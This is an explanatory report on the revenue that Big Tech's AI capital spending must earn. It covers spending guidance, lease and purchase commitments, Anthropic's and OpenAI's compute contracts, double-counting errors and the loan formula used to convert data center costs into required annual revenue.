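# How much revenue AI capital spending must earn, and how much AI deployment that implies

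## What AI capital spending is and who has to earn it back

AI capital spending, or "capex", is the money companies put into the long-lived assets that AI systems run on: chips, servers, buildings and power supply. Unlike spending on wages or electricity, it buys assets that companies expect to bring in money for years. Whether the spending makes sense therefore depends on some company's future sales.

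*Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) puts the cost of a typical 200-megawatt site for training AI models at roughly $8.2 billion. Such a site draws about as much electricity as 170,000 American homes. The computing equipment, including some 1,170 racks of chips, costs $5.6 billion, the building $2.2 billion, and the extra power supply $0.4 billion. At the same prices, a one-gigawatt campus, five times the size, costs about $41 billion.

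These assets last for different lengths of time. Accountants spread an asset's cost over its useful life, the number of years its owner expects it to earn money before it needs replacing. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) quotes Alphabet, the parent of Google, telling investors in October 2026 that its servers and networking equipment generally have useful lives of six years and its data centers seven to 40 years. If the 200-megawatt site's computing equipment lasts six years and everything else lasts 20, the site loses a little over $1 billion of value a year. The computing equipment accounts for nearly nine-tenths of that loss, so it is the main reason the owner must earn the money back quickly.

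### How much the companies spend

Combined capital spending by Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle rose from about $97 billion in 2020 to more than $400 billion in 2025, by Van Nieuwerburgh's count. It is projected to exceed $800 billion in 2026, which would be more than their combined operating cash flow for the first time. AI accounts for most of the growth, but not all of the spending.

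The companies' own forecasts support the 2026 figure. In January, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft were on course to spend at least $640 billion between them; by late October, Fitzgerald's tally of their guidance was $720–740 billion. Oracle spent $55.7 billion in the fiscal year it reported in June (Stan, 2026, *Oracle spent $55.7B on data centres, plans to raise $40B more*). Its finance chief expected a net $70 billion the following fiscal year, plus $20–25 billion of customer prepayments and timing differences (TMTPost, *甲骨文CFO：预计2027财年资本净支出为700亿美元*). The five companies' forecasts total $790 billion without those prepayments and timing differences, and up to $835 billion with them. These totals are approximate because Oracle's fiscal year does not match the calendar year.

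*Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) gives a similar total, $828 billion. It also covers five companies, but includes SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, instead of Oracle.

Capital spending has cut into free cash flow, the cash a company has left from its operations after that spending. Fitzgerald calculates that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft together had about $62 billion of free cash flow in the twelve months to September 2026, down from $209 billion a year earlier. In the third quarter, only Microsoft's was positive. Companies that are short of free cash flow turn to outsiders for money, and Van Nieuwerburgh describes a growing role for banks, private lenders, infrastructure funds and landlords who own the buildings and lease them back. These outsiders expect payment on a schedule, regardless of how much AI is earning by then.

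### Where a customer's dollar goes

A law firm might pay an application seller $1.00 for software that reviews contracts. An application seller builds a product for a particular job on top of another company's AI model. It pays a model developer, which trains frontier AI models (the most capable ones) and sells access to them; OpenAI and Anthropic are the best known. The model developer pays a data center owner for computing capacity. The data center owner owns or leases that capacity and rents it out or uses it. It can be a large cloud company such as Amazon or Microsoft, a specialist that rents out AI chips, or a model developer with its own sites. The data center owner buys its equipment from chip and server makers, of which Nvidia is the largest.

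Each of these companies has costs and wants a profit, so it passes on only part of the money it receives. The split below is invented, except for the model developer's payment for computing.

| Who | Receives | Pays out | Keeps for its own costs and profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application seller | $1.00 | $0.50 to the model developer | $0.50 |
| Model developer | $0.50 | $0.29 to the data center owner | $0.21 |
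| Data center owner | $0.29 | $0.13 for chips and servers, $0.02 for buildings and power supply, $0.07 for electricity and upkeep | $0.07 |
| Chip and server makers | $0.13 | Part of it to their own suppliers | The rest |

Thirteen cents of each dollar the law firm spends reach the hardware makers, so the firm, or customers like it, must spend nearly $8 for every dollar of chips and servers. If the firm bought directly from the model developer instead of the application seller, the figure would fall to a little under $4. The amount end customers have to pay depends heavily on how many companies stand between them and the chips, which a single multiple doesn't show.

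The computing share comes from Anthropic, which filed for a stock market listing in October 2026. *Anthropic*, a summary of the filing by the research firm Sacra, puts computing and infrastructure costs at $9.86 billion in the third quarter on revenue of $16.96 billion, or 58 cents per dollar. In the second quarter the share was about 48 cents. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reported that Anthropic had bought $5 billion of computing power on short-term agreements, which cost more than its long contracts. The 58 cents include the cost of training future models as well as answering customers, so they do not measure the profit on a sale. Training still belongs in an account of where the customer's money goes, since a developer that wants to last must eventually pay for it out of sales too.

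In the long run, every step in the chain needs a profit margin, but at any given moment some companies don't have one. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin was 15% in the third quarter, down from 19%, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). The adjusted figure leaves out pay in company stock and $2 billion of charges for matching employees' donations. With those included, Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million. Hardware makers are doing far better. Nvidia took in $81.6 billion in a single quarter early in 2026, $75.2 billion of it from data centers, a figure that Wang and Chen (2026) cite in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* as evidence that part of the boom rests on real earnings. They attribute the strength of the largest infrastructure firms partly to "bottleneck rents", the extra profit a supplier earns while its product is in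 short supply.

The chip maker gets its money around the time it delivers, while the data center owner must spend years collecting from developers and other users to earn back what it paid. To protect itself, the owner often asks a developer for a take-or-pay commitment, a contract to pay for computing capacity whether or not the developer uses it. This moves much of the risk to the developer, whose own customers have promised far less. For example, Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, explains that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage, and that many of its contracts let customers cut back or leave with little or no notice.

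Some of the money in the chain has come from investors rather than customers. Cloud companies buy shares in model developers, and the developers spend much of the cash on computing from the same cloud companies, who book it as revenue. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes this loop between Microsoft and OpenAI, and between Anthropic and its backers, Amazon and Google. The loop keeps data centers busy and pays their bills for a while, but it cannot permanently repay the investment, because the investors also want their money back and only end customers can supply it.

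How much end customers will pay depends on what AI does for them. The value capture rate is the share of the money a customer saves or gains from AI that the AI seller receives as revenue. If the contract software saves the law firm $4 of staff time for each dollar it costs, the AI seller's value capture rate is 25%. A useful product can still have a low value capture rate. Peterson (2026), in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, points out that firms with factories or distribution networks may take much of the gain from an AI-assisted product, leaving the model's developer with only an access fee.

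### Three meanings of "justify"

People who argue over whether revenue "justifies" AI spending often use different tests. Suppose a data center owner spends $100 million on servers with a useful life of five years, and pays $10 million a year for electricity, staff and repairs.

If "justify" means covering the running costs, $10 million of sales a year is enough. Covering running costs is the right test for whether to keep the servers on, since the purchase money is gone either way, but it doesn't show whether buying them was a good idea.

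To recover the capital as well, the owner needs another $20 million a year, or $30 million in all. After five years, investors have their $100 million back but have earned no return for waiting or taking risk.

Investors normally want more than that. Their hurdle rate is the minimum yearly return they demand from an investment. At a hurdle rate of 15%, the owner has to set aside about $30 million a year for five years to pay for the servers, as if repaying a loan at 15% interest. With running costs added, sales must reach about $40 million a year. This third figure is the required revenue, meaning the sales needed to cover the running and capital costs of the computing capacity, including a stated return to investors.

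So $10 million, $30 million and $40 million are all defensible answers for the same servers, and a writer who does not state the test can use any of them. Wang and Chen ask whether the investment produces durable cash flow after depreciation (the yearly loss of value as assets age) and energy costs, which rules out the $10 million answer.

The owner's operating cash margin is the share of revenue left after running costs and before the cost of the capital itself. In this example it is 75%, because $30 million of the $40 million remains. Utilization is the share of available computing time that the owner sells or uses productively. If customers rent the servers for only half the hours the owner planned on, the owner must charge twice as much per hour to meet its target.

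Lowering the hurdle rate from 15% to 10% reduces the required revenue only from about $40 million to $36 million, because five-year servers return the money quickly. The rate matters much more when the payoff is far away. Peterson calculated that OpenAI would need $1.32 trillion in annual revenue in ten years' time to support its March 2026 valuation of $852 billion at a 15% hurdle rate, but $571 billion at 10%, with every other assumption unchanged. In the 15% calculation, about three-quarters of the company's value comes from cash that arrives after year ten. The calculation concerns OpenAI's share price rather than its data centers, but the arithmetic is the same.

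### Revenue per year, over a lifetime and in total

The owner needs $40 million a year, or $200 million over the servers' five-year life. A newspaper could truthfully report that the company needs $200 million to justify its servers and sold only $40 million last year. Readers would think the company was failing, when it is exactly on target. Mistakes like this are common in press comparisons, usually because they compare a lifetime requirement with a single year's sales.

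Adding up the required earnings over several years gives another figure. Suppose the same company buys $100 million of servers every year for five years, and each batch starts earning in the year it is bought. The company needs to earn $40 million in the first year, $80 million in the second and $200 million in the fifth, when all five batches are running. The five-year total is $600 million.

The $200 million is both the lifetime revenue needed from one batch and the yearly revenue needed from five batches together. The two amounts are equal whenever spending has stayed level for a whole useful life. When spending grows fast, the revenue needed in the current year falls well short of the lifetime revenue needed from that year's purchases. The five large companies roughly doubled their spending between 2025 and 2026, so an analyst who treats the two amounts as equal will expect far too much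 revenue too early.

Actual sales can be measured as run-rate revenue, which is a recent month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a year, or as revenue booked over twelve months. The two differ widely for a company growing as fast as Anthropic. Sacra estimates a run-rate of $80 billion at the end of October 2026. Four times the third quarter's revenue gives $68 billion, and revenue booked over the twelve months to September was about $35 billion. None of these figures is wrong, but only the last is money Anthropic earned in a year, and the first assumes that customers will keep spending at October's pace. Where a developer publishes only run-rates, an analyst can estimate its yearly revenue. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) does this by drawing a smooth growth curve between the published run-rates and adding up the revenue under it for the calendar year.

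### The order of the analysis

Working out the consequences of $800 billion of spending takes five steps. The first is to count the spending, including what companies have committed to in contracts but not yet paid. The second is to convert that total into required revenue per year, stating the assumed useful life, hurdle rate and operating cash margin. The third is to compare the required revenue with what AI earns now, counting a law firm's dollar only once even when several companies each receive part of it.

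The next step is to convert the required revenue into the amount of human work replaced and the number of AI agents running. An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task of many steps with little human direction. Earlier errors carry through to these estimates, so a hurdle rate that is too low yields too little required revenue and too few agents. The last step is to test whether the payments that fall due affect developers' release decisions, meaning when, to whom and with what safeguards they make a model available.

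## Counting the spending and the contracts behind it

The count starts with guidance, the spending forecasts companies give investors each quarter. After their third-quarter results, Amazon expected to spend about $220 billion in 2026, Alphabet $195–205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135–145 billion. Fitzgerald puts their combined spending to the end of September at more than $515 billion. To meet their forecasts, the four would need to spend $205–225 billion in the fourth quarter, about what they spent in the third. Adding Oracle's net $70 billion brings the total for the five companies to roughly $800 billion.

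The companies have not yet given dollar figures for their 2027 spending. Alphabet expects its spending to "increase significantly" and Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more". Fitzgerald thinks Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta will likely spend $1 trillion in total, about 37% above the midpoint of their 2026 guidance. This is one writer's extrapolation, and analysts who use it should say so.

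Guidance can also change for reasons unrelated to demand. Microsoft cut its 2026 figure by $5 billion in October because outside firms were late in delivering capacity. Definitions of spending vary too. EconoTimes' *Big Tech Earnings Put AI Returns in Focus Ahead of Fed Decision* gives a July estimate of nearly $800 billion from the data firm FactSet, which includes customer prepayments and finance leases (leases that accountants treat much like purchases). Adding all leases to that estimate would count some buildings and equipment twice.

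### Leases that have not begun and purchase commitments

Companies rarely give guidance more than a year ahead, but they sign contracts that run for decades. A lease that has not begun is an agreement to rent a building or equipment that the landlord has not yet handed over. A purchase commitment is an agreement to buy equipment, power or services later. Neither normally appears on the company's balance sheet until the landlord or supplier delivers, so analysts have to look for them in the notes to the accounts.

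The credit rating agency Moody's put the big cloud companies' leases not yet begun at about $662 billion early in 2026. Stanciuc's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI* (2026) reports that by late October, Bloomberg's count for Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle had reached $1.3 trillion, plus $1.9 trillion in other orders. The total omits some large items, including existing leases and debt, and its order figures for Microsoft date from June, according to IT之家's *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026). It also includes spending that has little to do with data centers, such as Meta's consumer hardware and content licenses at Alphabet and Amazon.

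The companies' figures are hard to add up because each company uses different rules. *Purchase Commitments, Explained* (Sean, 2026) compares the filings for September 30.

| Company | Leases not yet begun | Purchase commitments | How the company counts purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | $130.5 billion | $924.4 billion | Includes open orders; uses the maximum where price or volume can change |
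| Meta | $355.7 billion | $454.5 billion | Only contracts it cannot cancel; uses the minimum where amounts can change |
| Amazon | $164.9 billion | $254.4 billion | Leaves out routine orders it can generally cancel; uses the minimum where amounts can change |

Alphabet's figure is therefore closer to an upper bound, while Amazon's and Meta's are closer to lower bounds. Microsoft's filing for the same quarter includes no total.

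Commitments also overlap with spending guidance. Alphabet spent $132.0 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and expects to spend about $200 billion over the whole year. Adding the $200 billion to its purchase commitments and leases gives $1.25 trillion. But about $68 billion of the $200 billion is still unspent, and much of it will probably pay for orders already in the commitments. Adding only the $132.0 billion already spent gives $1.19 trillion. Including a forecast for 2027 would increase the overlap, because $213.4 billion of Alphabet's commitments fall due within twelve months.

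Some of these commitments are for running costs, such as Alphabet's energy contracts, which extend as late as 2054. An analyst who includes those contracts in the capital total and later adds electricity as a running cost counts the same power twice. It is safer to use yearly capital spending as the base and treat the commitments as evidence of how firm next year's forecast is.

Leases need different treatment because the landlord often pays for the building, and that spending may not appear in any large technology company's guidance. Meta, for instance, owns 20% of data center projects in Louisiana and Texas with a combined expected cost of $41 billion. Its partners must provide the other $32.8 billion, which belongs in the capital total. Meta's future rent should be left out because it repays the partners for that spending.

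### What Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to pay

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26 to go public, giving outsiders their first detailed look at its contracts. Press accounts of the filing gave several totals. Kahn reported at least $475 billion in future cloud purchases, or as much as $750 billion including leases of computing chips. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gave a third figure and also described Anthropic's plans to set up its own data centers.

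The total then rose in two amendments. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) gives $895.4 billion for the first. *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, for the second, dated November 10. New contracts, a later reporting date and a wider definition could all have contributed to the increase since October, so it should not be read as $150 billion of new orders in two weeks.

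The timing of Anthropic's commitments matters more than their total. The company owes $70.7 billion in the twelve months after September 30, 2026, and expects to incur $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. Nearly all the remaining $449 billion falls between 2031 and 2045. The average is about $106 billion a year through 2030 and $30 billion a year afterwards.

The $70.7 billion is twice the revenue Anthropic booked in the year to September, though below its October run-rate of about $80 billion. The company can therefore pay next year's bill from sales only if customers keep spending at close to the current pace. But Kahn reports that in June customers had contracted for only about $10.8 billion of future sales. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in December 2025 that the company plans around a growth scenario near the 10th percentile, one it expects to beat about nine times in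 ten. If it has kept to that rule, it should be able to pay even in a weak year, but outsiders cannot check the forecast behind it.

The largest known payments go to companies that also invest in Anthropic. Under take-or-pay commitments, Google will receive at least $121.3 billion, Amazon $110.0 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). Other suppliers include SpaceX and the specialist GPU clouds Nscale and Lambda. Anthropic also has a 20-year lease on about 401 megawatts at a Kentucky site belonging to TeraWulf, a data center company. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* traces the lease to TeraWulf's own filing.

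OpenAI's total has gone down as well as up. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote in November 2025 that the company had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. In February 2026, CNBC reported that OpenAI was telling investors to expect about $600 billion of spending on computing by 2030. The second total is less than half the first but covers fewer years. If it is spread over 2026 to 2030, the annual average fell by nearly a third, from $175 billion to $120 billion. The larger total also appears to have included plans with chip makers that were still some way from becoming orders.

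The best-known contracts from that period are with cloud companies. OpenAI agreed to buy $250 billion of computing from Microsoft and, according to the Wall Street Journal, $300 billion from Oracle over about five years. It signed a $38 billion agreement with Amazon in November 2025 and expanded it by $100 billion the following February. Its contracts with CoreWeave, a specialist GPU cloud, were worth up to $22.4 billion. These contracts total about $710 billion, which is more than the $600 billion target but consistent with it, because some of the payments fall after 2030.

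### Counting a contract and its data center once

The most common mistake here is to add a developer's contract to the cloud company's cost of building for that contract. Anthropic's contract with Amazon, for example, has a $110.0 billion minimum. Suppose Amazon spends $60 billion on chips and buildings to serve the contract and $25 billion on electricity, staff and repairs, which leaves $25 billion as a return for its investors. The split is invented, but any split has to add up to $110 billion, so adding the $60 billion to the contract would count it twice.

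Adding Anthropic's $110 billion contract to Amazon's $60 billion construction cost gives $170 billion, but this counts the construction cost twice, because the contract payments already cover it. The correct total is $110 billion, plus whatever Anthropic needs for its own staff and profit. Converting Amazon's $60 billion into required revenue first makes the error larger. Running costs and a return raise the $60 billion to $110 billion, and adding the contract then gives $220 billion, which counts the same $110 billion twice.

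Either starting point works alone. The data center owner's spending is usually better for an industry total, because owners also build for their own products and for customers who have not signed contracts. Anthropic's contract then shows how much of the revenue Amazon needs is already under contract.

The exception is capacity whose owner is outside the count. If the analyst has added up only the five largest companies' spending, the TeraWulf site is missing, and so are some of Anthropic's chips. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes a deal in which a company set up for the purpose borrows about $36 billion, buys Google's own AI chips and leases them to Anthropic. Those chips can turn up in three places:

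- Alphabet's purchase commitments, which include components for products it sells
- the debt of the company that buys the chips
- Anthropic's lease obligations

Only one of the three belongs in the total. The purchase price is the natural choice, because somebody has to recover it.

The same problem arises between cloud companies. Meta's $454.5 billion of purchase commitments includes computing it will rent from outside providers. If the count also includes one of those providers, it counts the same capacity twice, as both the provider's building costs and Meta's rental payments. The Wall Street Journal's August count of about $3 trillion, reported in 凤凰网科技's *AI军备竞赛成本被低估* (2026), may also double-count, because its nine companies include both chip suppliers, such as Nvidia, and their customers.

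### What a contract obliges the buyer to pay

A headline contract value can include money that the buyer can avoid paying. Anthropic's agreement with SpaceX costs $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, according to Cape Fear Advisors, or $40 billion counted from October 2026. But either side can cancel on 90 days' notice, so only three months of payments, about $3.75 billion, are firm. The rest is a reasonable forecast of what Anthropic will spend if it still wants the capacity, and should be counted separately.

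Options can inflate a total in the same way, because they give the buyer a right without an obligation. Meta's lease on Hyperion, its huge data center project in Louisiana, runs for four years from 2029, with options to extend it to 20 years. 凤凰网科技 puts the initial commitment at about $12.3 billion. Meta has also promised to cover bondholders' losses if it leaves before the 20 years are over, so it may have to pay even if it doesn't extend the lease. Meta considers a payment unlikely and has recorded no liability for it. An analyst should count the four years as firm and list the guarantee alongside them, without adding the other 16 years of rent.

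Other contracts reduce the buyer's commitment if the supplier resells the capacity. Meta has up to $14.7 billion of such cloud commitments over five years. Alphabet's energy contracts generally have take-or-pay minimums and substantial termination fees, so cancelling them would save only part of the money. Payments can also be delayed without anyone invoking a clause. Anthropic pays Google, Amazon and Microsoft only as they hand over the capacity, so a data center that opens a year late delays the payments by about a year.

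Letters of intent and press releases are weaker still. In September 2025 Nvidia and OpenAI announced a letter of intent under which Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion as OpenAI installed at least 10 gigawatts of its systems. Two months later Nvidia warned investors that it might never reach a final agreement. In February 2026 it put $30 billion into an OpenAI funding round instead. Counting the $100 billion as committed would have overstated Nvidia's investment by $70 billion. Smaller announcements need checking too. Cape Fear Advisors found Anthropic's reported $6.8 billion deal with CoreWeave in a CoreWeave press release but not in any of CoreWeave's filings with the US securities regulator.

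### When suppliers finance their customers

In supplier financing, a seller gives its customer money to buy from it. Cloud companies do this when they invest in model developers that buy their computing, and chip makers have made similar deals. Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in a developer, which spends all of it on computing from that company. To provide the computing, the cloud company spends $6 billion on equipment and $2 billion on running costs.

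The investment, the contract and the equipment add up to $26 billion, but only $6 billion of capital went into long-lived assets. The investment adds nothing to that capital total. The cloud company can report $10 billion of sales, but it has paid out $18 billion and received $10 billion, so it is $8 billion out of pocket and holds shares in the developer. No end customer has paid anything yet, so the sales the investment funds should not count as evidence that AI is earning back its cost.

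Alphabet invests in Anthropic and sells it computing, and it also owns shares in SpaceX, another of Anthropic's suppliers. Changes in the value of such stakes can outweigh ordinary profits. 凤凰网科技's *投资亏损86亿美元，谷歌母公司第三季度净利润下降25%、股价大跌10%* (2026) reports that Alphabet gained $99.0 billion in the second quarter from shareholdings that included SpaceX and Anthropic, and lost $8.7 billion on its shareholdings in the third. Neither figure is AI revenue, and an analyst should exclude both before using Alphabet's profit to judge whether its data centers are profitable.

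Oracle plans to use supplier financing and customer prepayments to reduce the cash it puts in at the start of a project. These arrangements do not change what the servers cost. Oracle's net $70 billion is the right figure for its own financing needs, but the $20–25 billion of prepayments and timing differences that its guidance leaves out may also be paying for equipment. The five companies' physical investment could therefore be nearer the top of their $790–835 billion range than the bottom.

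### Why forecasts in gigawatts and dollars differ

The build-out can also be measured in power capacity. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that the United States will complete 183 gigawatts of data centers by 2032 and another 118 gigawatts later. He puts investment at about $10.3 trillion over 2025–2032. At his price of about $41 billion per gigawatt, the first 183 gigawatts cost $7.5 trillion. The other $2.8 trillion would be early spending on projects that open after 2032.

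In *Tracking Trillions*, a Goldman Sachs analysis, Lee and Greenbaum (2026) estimate AI capital spending from chip sales. They take Wall Street's forecasts of Nvidia's data center revenue and assume that Nvidia receives 75% of all spending on computing equipment. Each chip costs $80,500, including its share of the server, and draws 3,000 watts, plus a fifth more for cooling and other overhead. They use the number of chips to calculate the power supply and buildings needed, allowing for some existing space. They estimate that AI capital spending will rise from $765 billion in 2026 to $1.6 trillion in 2031, totaling $7.6 trillion over the six years.

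Both estimates average a little under $1.3 trillion a year, but Van Nieuwerburgh's covers only the United States, while Nvidia sells to the whole world. If the American projects are all built as planned, the sales forecasts leave almost nothing for other countries. More likely, some American projects will shrink, be delayed or never open. Cancelling a fifth of the 183 gigawatts would cut the investment by about $1.5 trillion. The Goldman Sachs figure for 2026 is close to the companies' guidance partly because analysts use that guidance to forecast Nvidia's sales, so it is a poor independent check.

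Lee and Greenbaum argue that the size of the investment depends mainly on four assumptions, even before anyone asks whether customers will pay:

- **How long chips last.** A company that wants to keep $100 billion of chips running for 12 years buys three sets if they last four years and two if they last six. The difference is $100 billion.
- **What data centers cost.** Large cloud facilities used to cost roughly $10 million per megawatt, and new AI sites cost $15–20 million. Some buildings designed less than two years ago may already lack the power and cooling for the next chips.
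- **Which chips companies buy.** Custom chips can be cheaper than Nvidia's, but they reduce total spending only if buyers have a fixed need for computing. If buyers use the savings to get more computing, spending stays about the same.
- **How long construction takes.** Shortages of grid connections, transformers and skilled workers mostly delay spending. If enough projects stall at once, though, investors may start to doubt the demand and cut their plans.

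In May 2026 Lee and Greenbaum judged that delays were still mainly a timing problem, though only narrowly. Power shortages can raise spending, because some owners build their own generators instead of waiting for the grid. The generators let them start earlier but add no computing capacity once the grid connection arrives.

Rising prices are harder to spot because they look like growth in a dollar forecast. Under the Goldman Sachs assumptions, $100 billion buys about 1.24 million chips, which need about 4.5 gigawatts. If more expensive memory raises the price of a chip by 20%, the same money buys 1.04 million chips, which need 3.7 gigawatts. A model that keeps the old price would still predict 4.5 gigawatts and include buildings and power plants for chips that nobody has bought.

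Lee and Greenbaum expect memory prices to have only a modest effect on their long-run total because they think new factories will bring prices back down. That may be right over six years, but a company buying during a shortage still has to recover the higher price. If the computing equipment for Van Nieuwerburgh's 200-megawatt site cost 20% more, the site would cost $9.3 billion instead of $8.2 billion, and the owner would have the same 1,170 racks to earn it back.

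## Converting capital into required revenue per year

The required revenue per year is the yearly capital charge divided by the operating cash margin. The capital charge is the equal annual payment that recovers the purchase price and earns the hurdle rate over the asset's useful life.

yearly capital charge = K × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ)

required revenue = yearly capital charge ÷ operating cash margin

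Here K is the purchase price, r the hurdle rate and n the useful life in years.

Banks use the same formula for loans with equal yearly payments. To an investor who demands a return of r, a payment of P in t years is worth P ÷ (1 + r)ᵗ today, so n yearly payments are worth P × (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ) ÷ r. If that value equals K, the investor earns exactly the return demanded, and solving for P gives the charge.

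For $100 million of servers that last three years, at a 10% hurdle rate, the charge is $40.2 million a year:

| Year | Owed to investors at the start | Return due at 10% | Payment | Still owed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100.0 million | $10.0 million | $40.2 million | $69.8 million |
| 2 | $69.8 million | $7.0 million | $40.2 million | $36.6 million |
| 3 | $36.6 million | $3.7 million | $40.2 million | $0 |

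Investors get part of their money back each year, so the return they are due shrinks over time. A common shortcut instead charges the return on the full original amount every year. Tunguz, a venture investor, divides $431 billion of capital spending by five years and adds 5% annual interest on the whole $431 billion. This gives about $108 billion a year, which requires $180 billion of revenue at a 60% margin. The loan formula gives $100 billion a year and $166 billion of revenue. The shortcut's result is 8% too high at a 5% rate and 17% too high at 15%, so it is fine for a rough check at low rates but not for comparing hurdle rates.

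### One gigawatt, worked through

Van Nieuwerburgh's one-gigawatt campus costs $41 billion, of which $28 billion is computing equipment and $13 billion is buildings and power supply. The example below uses a 10% hurdle rate, a six-year life for the equipment, and an assumed 20-year life for the buildings and power supply.

| Asset | Cost | Useful life | Charge per dollar | Yearly charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
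| Computing equipment | $28 billion | 6 years | $0.230 | $6.4 billion |
| Buildings and power supply | $13 billion | 20 years | $0.117 | $1.5 billion |
| Total | $41 billion | | | $8.0 billion |

At a 50% operating cash margin, the campus needs about $16 billion of revenue a year. The assumed life of the buildings has little effect on this figure, because computing equipment makes up two-thirds of the cost and four-fifths of the annual charge. A 15-year building life would raise the required revenue to $16.3 billion, and a 30-year life would lower it to $15.6 billion.

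The hurdle rate here is "unlevered", meaning it applies to the whole $41 billion, whether the money comes from lenders or shareholders. An owner that borrows most of the money at 6% can pay its shareholders far more than 10% from the same sales, but the campus must still earn $16 billion to return 10% overall.

The next table gives required revenue for one gigawatt, in billions of dollars a year, under different hurdle rates and margins.

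| Hurdle rate | 33% margin | 50% margin | 67% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19.9 | 13.1 | 9.8 |
| 10% | 24.1 | 15.9 | 11.9 |
| 15% | 28.7 | 19.0 | 14.1 |

Cutting the margin from 50% to 33% increases required revenue more than raising the hurdle rate from 10% to 15%, so the margin needs at least as much attention as the rate.

A 50% margin implies running costs of $8 billion a year per gigawatt, far more than it costs to keep the machines on. A cost model for a one-gigawatt site from Epoch AI, a research group, uses an electricity price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, average power use of 71% of the maximum, and 14% extra power for cooling and other overhead. This gives an electricity bill of about $0.6 billion a year. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026), by three Bank of Italy economists, puts all the running costs of a rack of 72 Nvidia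 chips at about $0.2 million a year. Van Nieuwerburgh's gigawatt holds about 5,850 racks, so that comes to $1.2 billion a year.

An owner that only rents out machines would then need about $9 billion a year, at a margin of 87%. The $16 billion is based on a 50% margin, which suits a company that sells finished AI services and also pays for engineers, software, sales staff and research. Both figures are correct for the same campus, but they apply to different kinds of company. Comparing the $16 billion with the rent that cloud companies charge therefore makes the owner look much worse off than it is.

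Epoch AI's model also provides a check on the capital side. It uses the same loan formula, with charges of $0.24 per dollar of servers and $0.13 per dollar of buildings, and gives a total of $8.5 billion a year per gigawatt for capital and running costs. Epoch AI counts only the power that reaches the computing equipment, while Van Nieuwerburgh counts power for the whole site. Adjusted for that difference, his costs are about $11 billion. Epoch AI's charges per dollar are slightly higher than those in the worked example, so its lower total must come from cheaper equipment or buildings, or from lower running costs. Epoch AI also assumes an older generation of Nvidia racks.

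A more serious error is to use reported operating margins, which are usually calculated after depreciation and so already account for the cost of the chips. The example campus takes in $15.9 billion, pays $8.0 billion in running costs and records $5.3 billion of depreciation, which leaves a reported margin of about 17%. Dividing the capital charge by 17% instead of 50% counts the cost of the chips twice and gives a required revenue of $48 billion, three times the correct figure.

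### From one gigawatt to the Columbia total

EconoTimes' *Model Puts Mature Revenue Need at $3.55 Trillion for U.S. AI Capacity* (2026) reports the October version of the model Van Nieuwerburgh developed at Columbia Business School. In the model, 188 gigawatts of new American capacity are operating by 2032, at a cost of nearly $9 trillion. To earn 10% a year, that capacity would need $3.55 trillion in annual revenue once it is running at its mature level. This figure is a requirement, not a forecast of 2032 sales.

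Multiplying 188 gigawatts by the worked example's $15.9 billion per gigawatt gives only $3.0 trillion. The difference is probably due to rising construction costs in Van Nieuwerburgh's model. On Brookings' podcast *The $10 trillion question* (2026), he puts the cost of a 100-megawatt site at about $4.1 billion in 2025 and raises it by 4% a year, according to the transcript published by 许 in *史上最大投资潮！AI基建年均达美国GDP的3.6%，是铁路时代1.6倍、互联网时代的3倍*.

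If owners complete the 188 gigawatts in equal yearly amounts from 2025 to 2032, the cost per gigawatt rises from $41 billion to $54 billion and averages $47.2 billion. The total cost is $8.9 trillion, which matches the reported "nearly $9 trillion", and the required revenue is $3.45 trillion. The remaining $0.1 trillion is small enough to come from construction timing or other model details.

The 4% rise in cost is compatible with computing getting cheaper because Van Nieuwerburgh measures data centers by power, not by the amount of computing they do. Each new generation of chips does more computing per megawatt, but the newest racks can still cost more. Cheaper computing also leads people to use more of it, so it need not reduce the number of megawatts that companies want. A gigawatt built later must therefore earn more revenue, but it also has more computing to sell.

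Rising costs explain the September draft less well. EconoTimes' *Five Cloud Firms Face a Projected $93.4 Billion Cash Flow Gap* (2026) gives the draft's required revenue as about $3.7 trillion for 183 gigawatts, or roughly $20 billion per gigawatt. That is 28% above the worked example, an increase that would take more than six years if costs rose 4% a year. The October figure is $18.9 billion per gigawatt. Van Nieuwerburgh must have changed something besides the amount of capacity between versions, so anyone who quotes the model should give the month.

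The two reports also give results under other assumptions, and the loan formula reproduces them closely. The table starts from each draft's central figure, $3.55 trillion in October and $3.725 trillion in September.

| Draft | Changed assumption | Formula multiplies the central figure by | Formula gives | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October | 33% margin | 1.52 | $5.38 trillion | $5.38 trillion |
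| October | Three-year equipment life | 1.61 | $5.71 trillion | $5.7 trillion |
| September | 5% return, 67% margin | 0.62 | $2.29 trillion | $2.29 trillion |
| September | 15% return, 33% margin | 1.80 | $6.72 trillion | $6.72 trillion |

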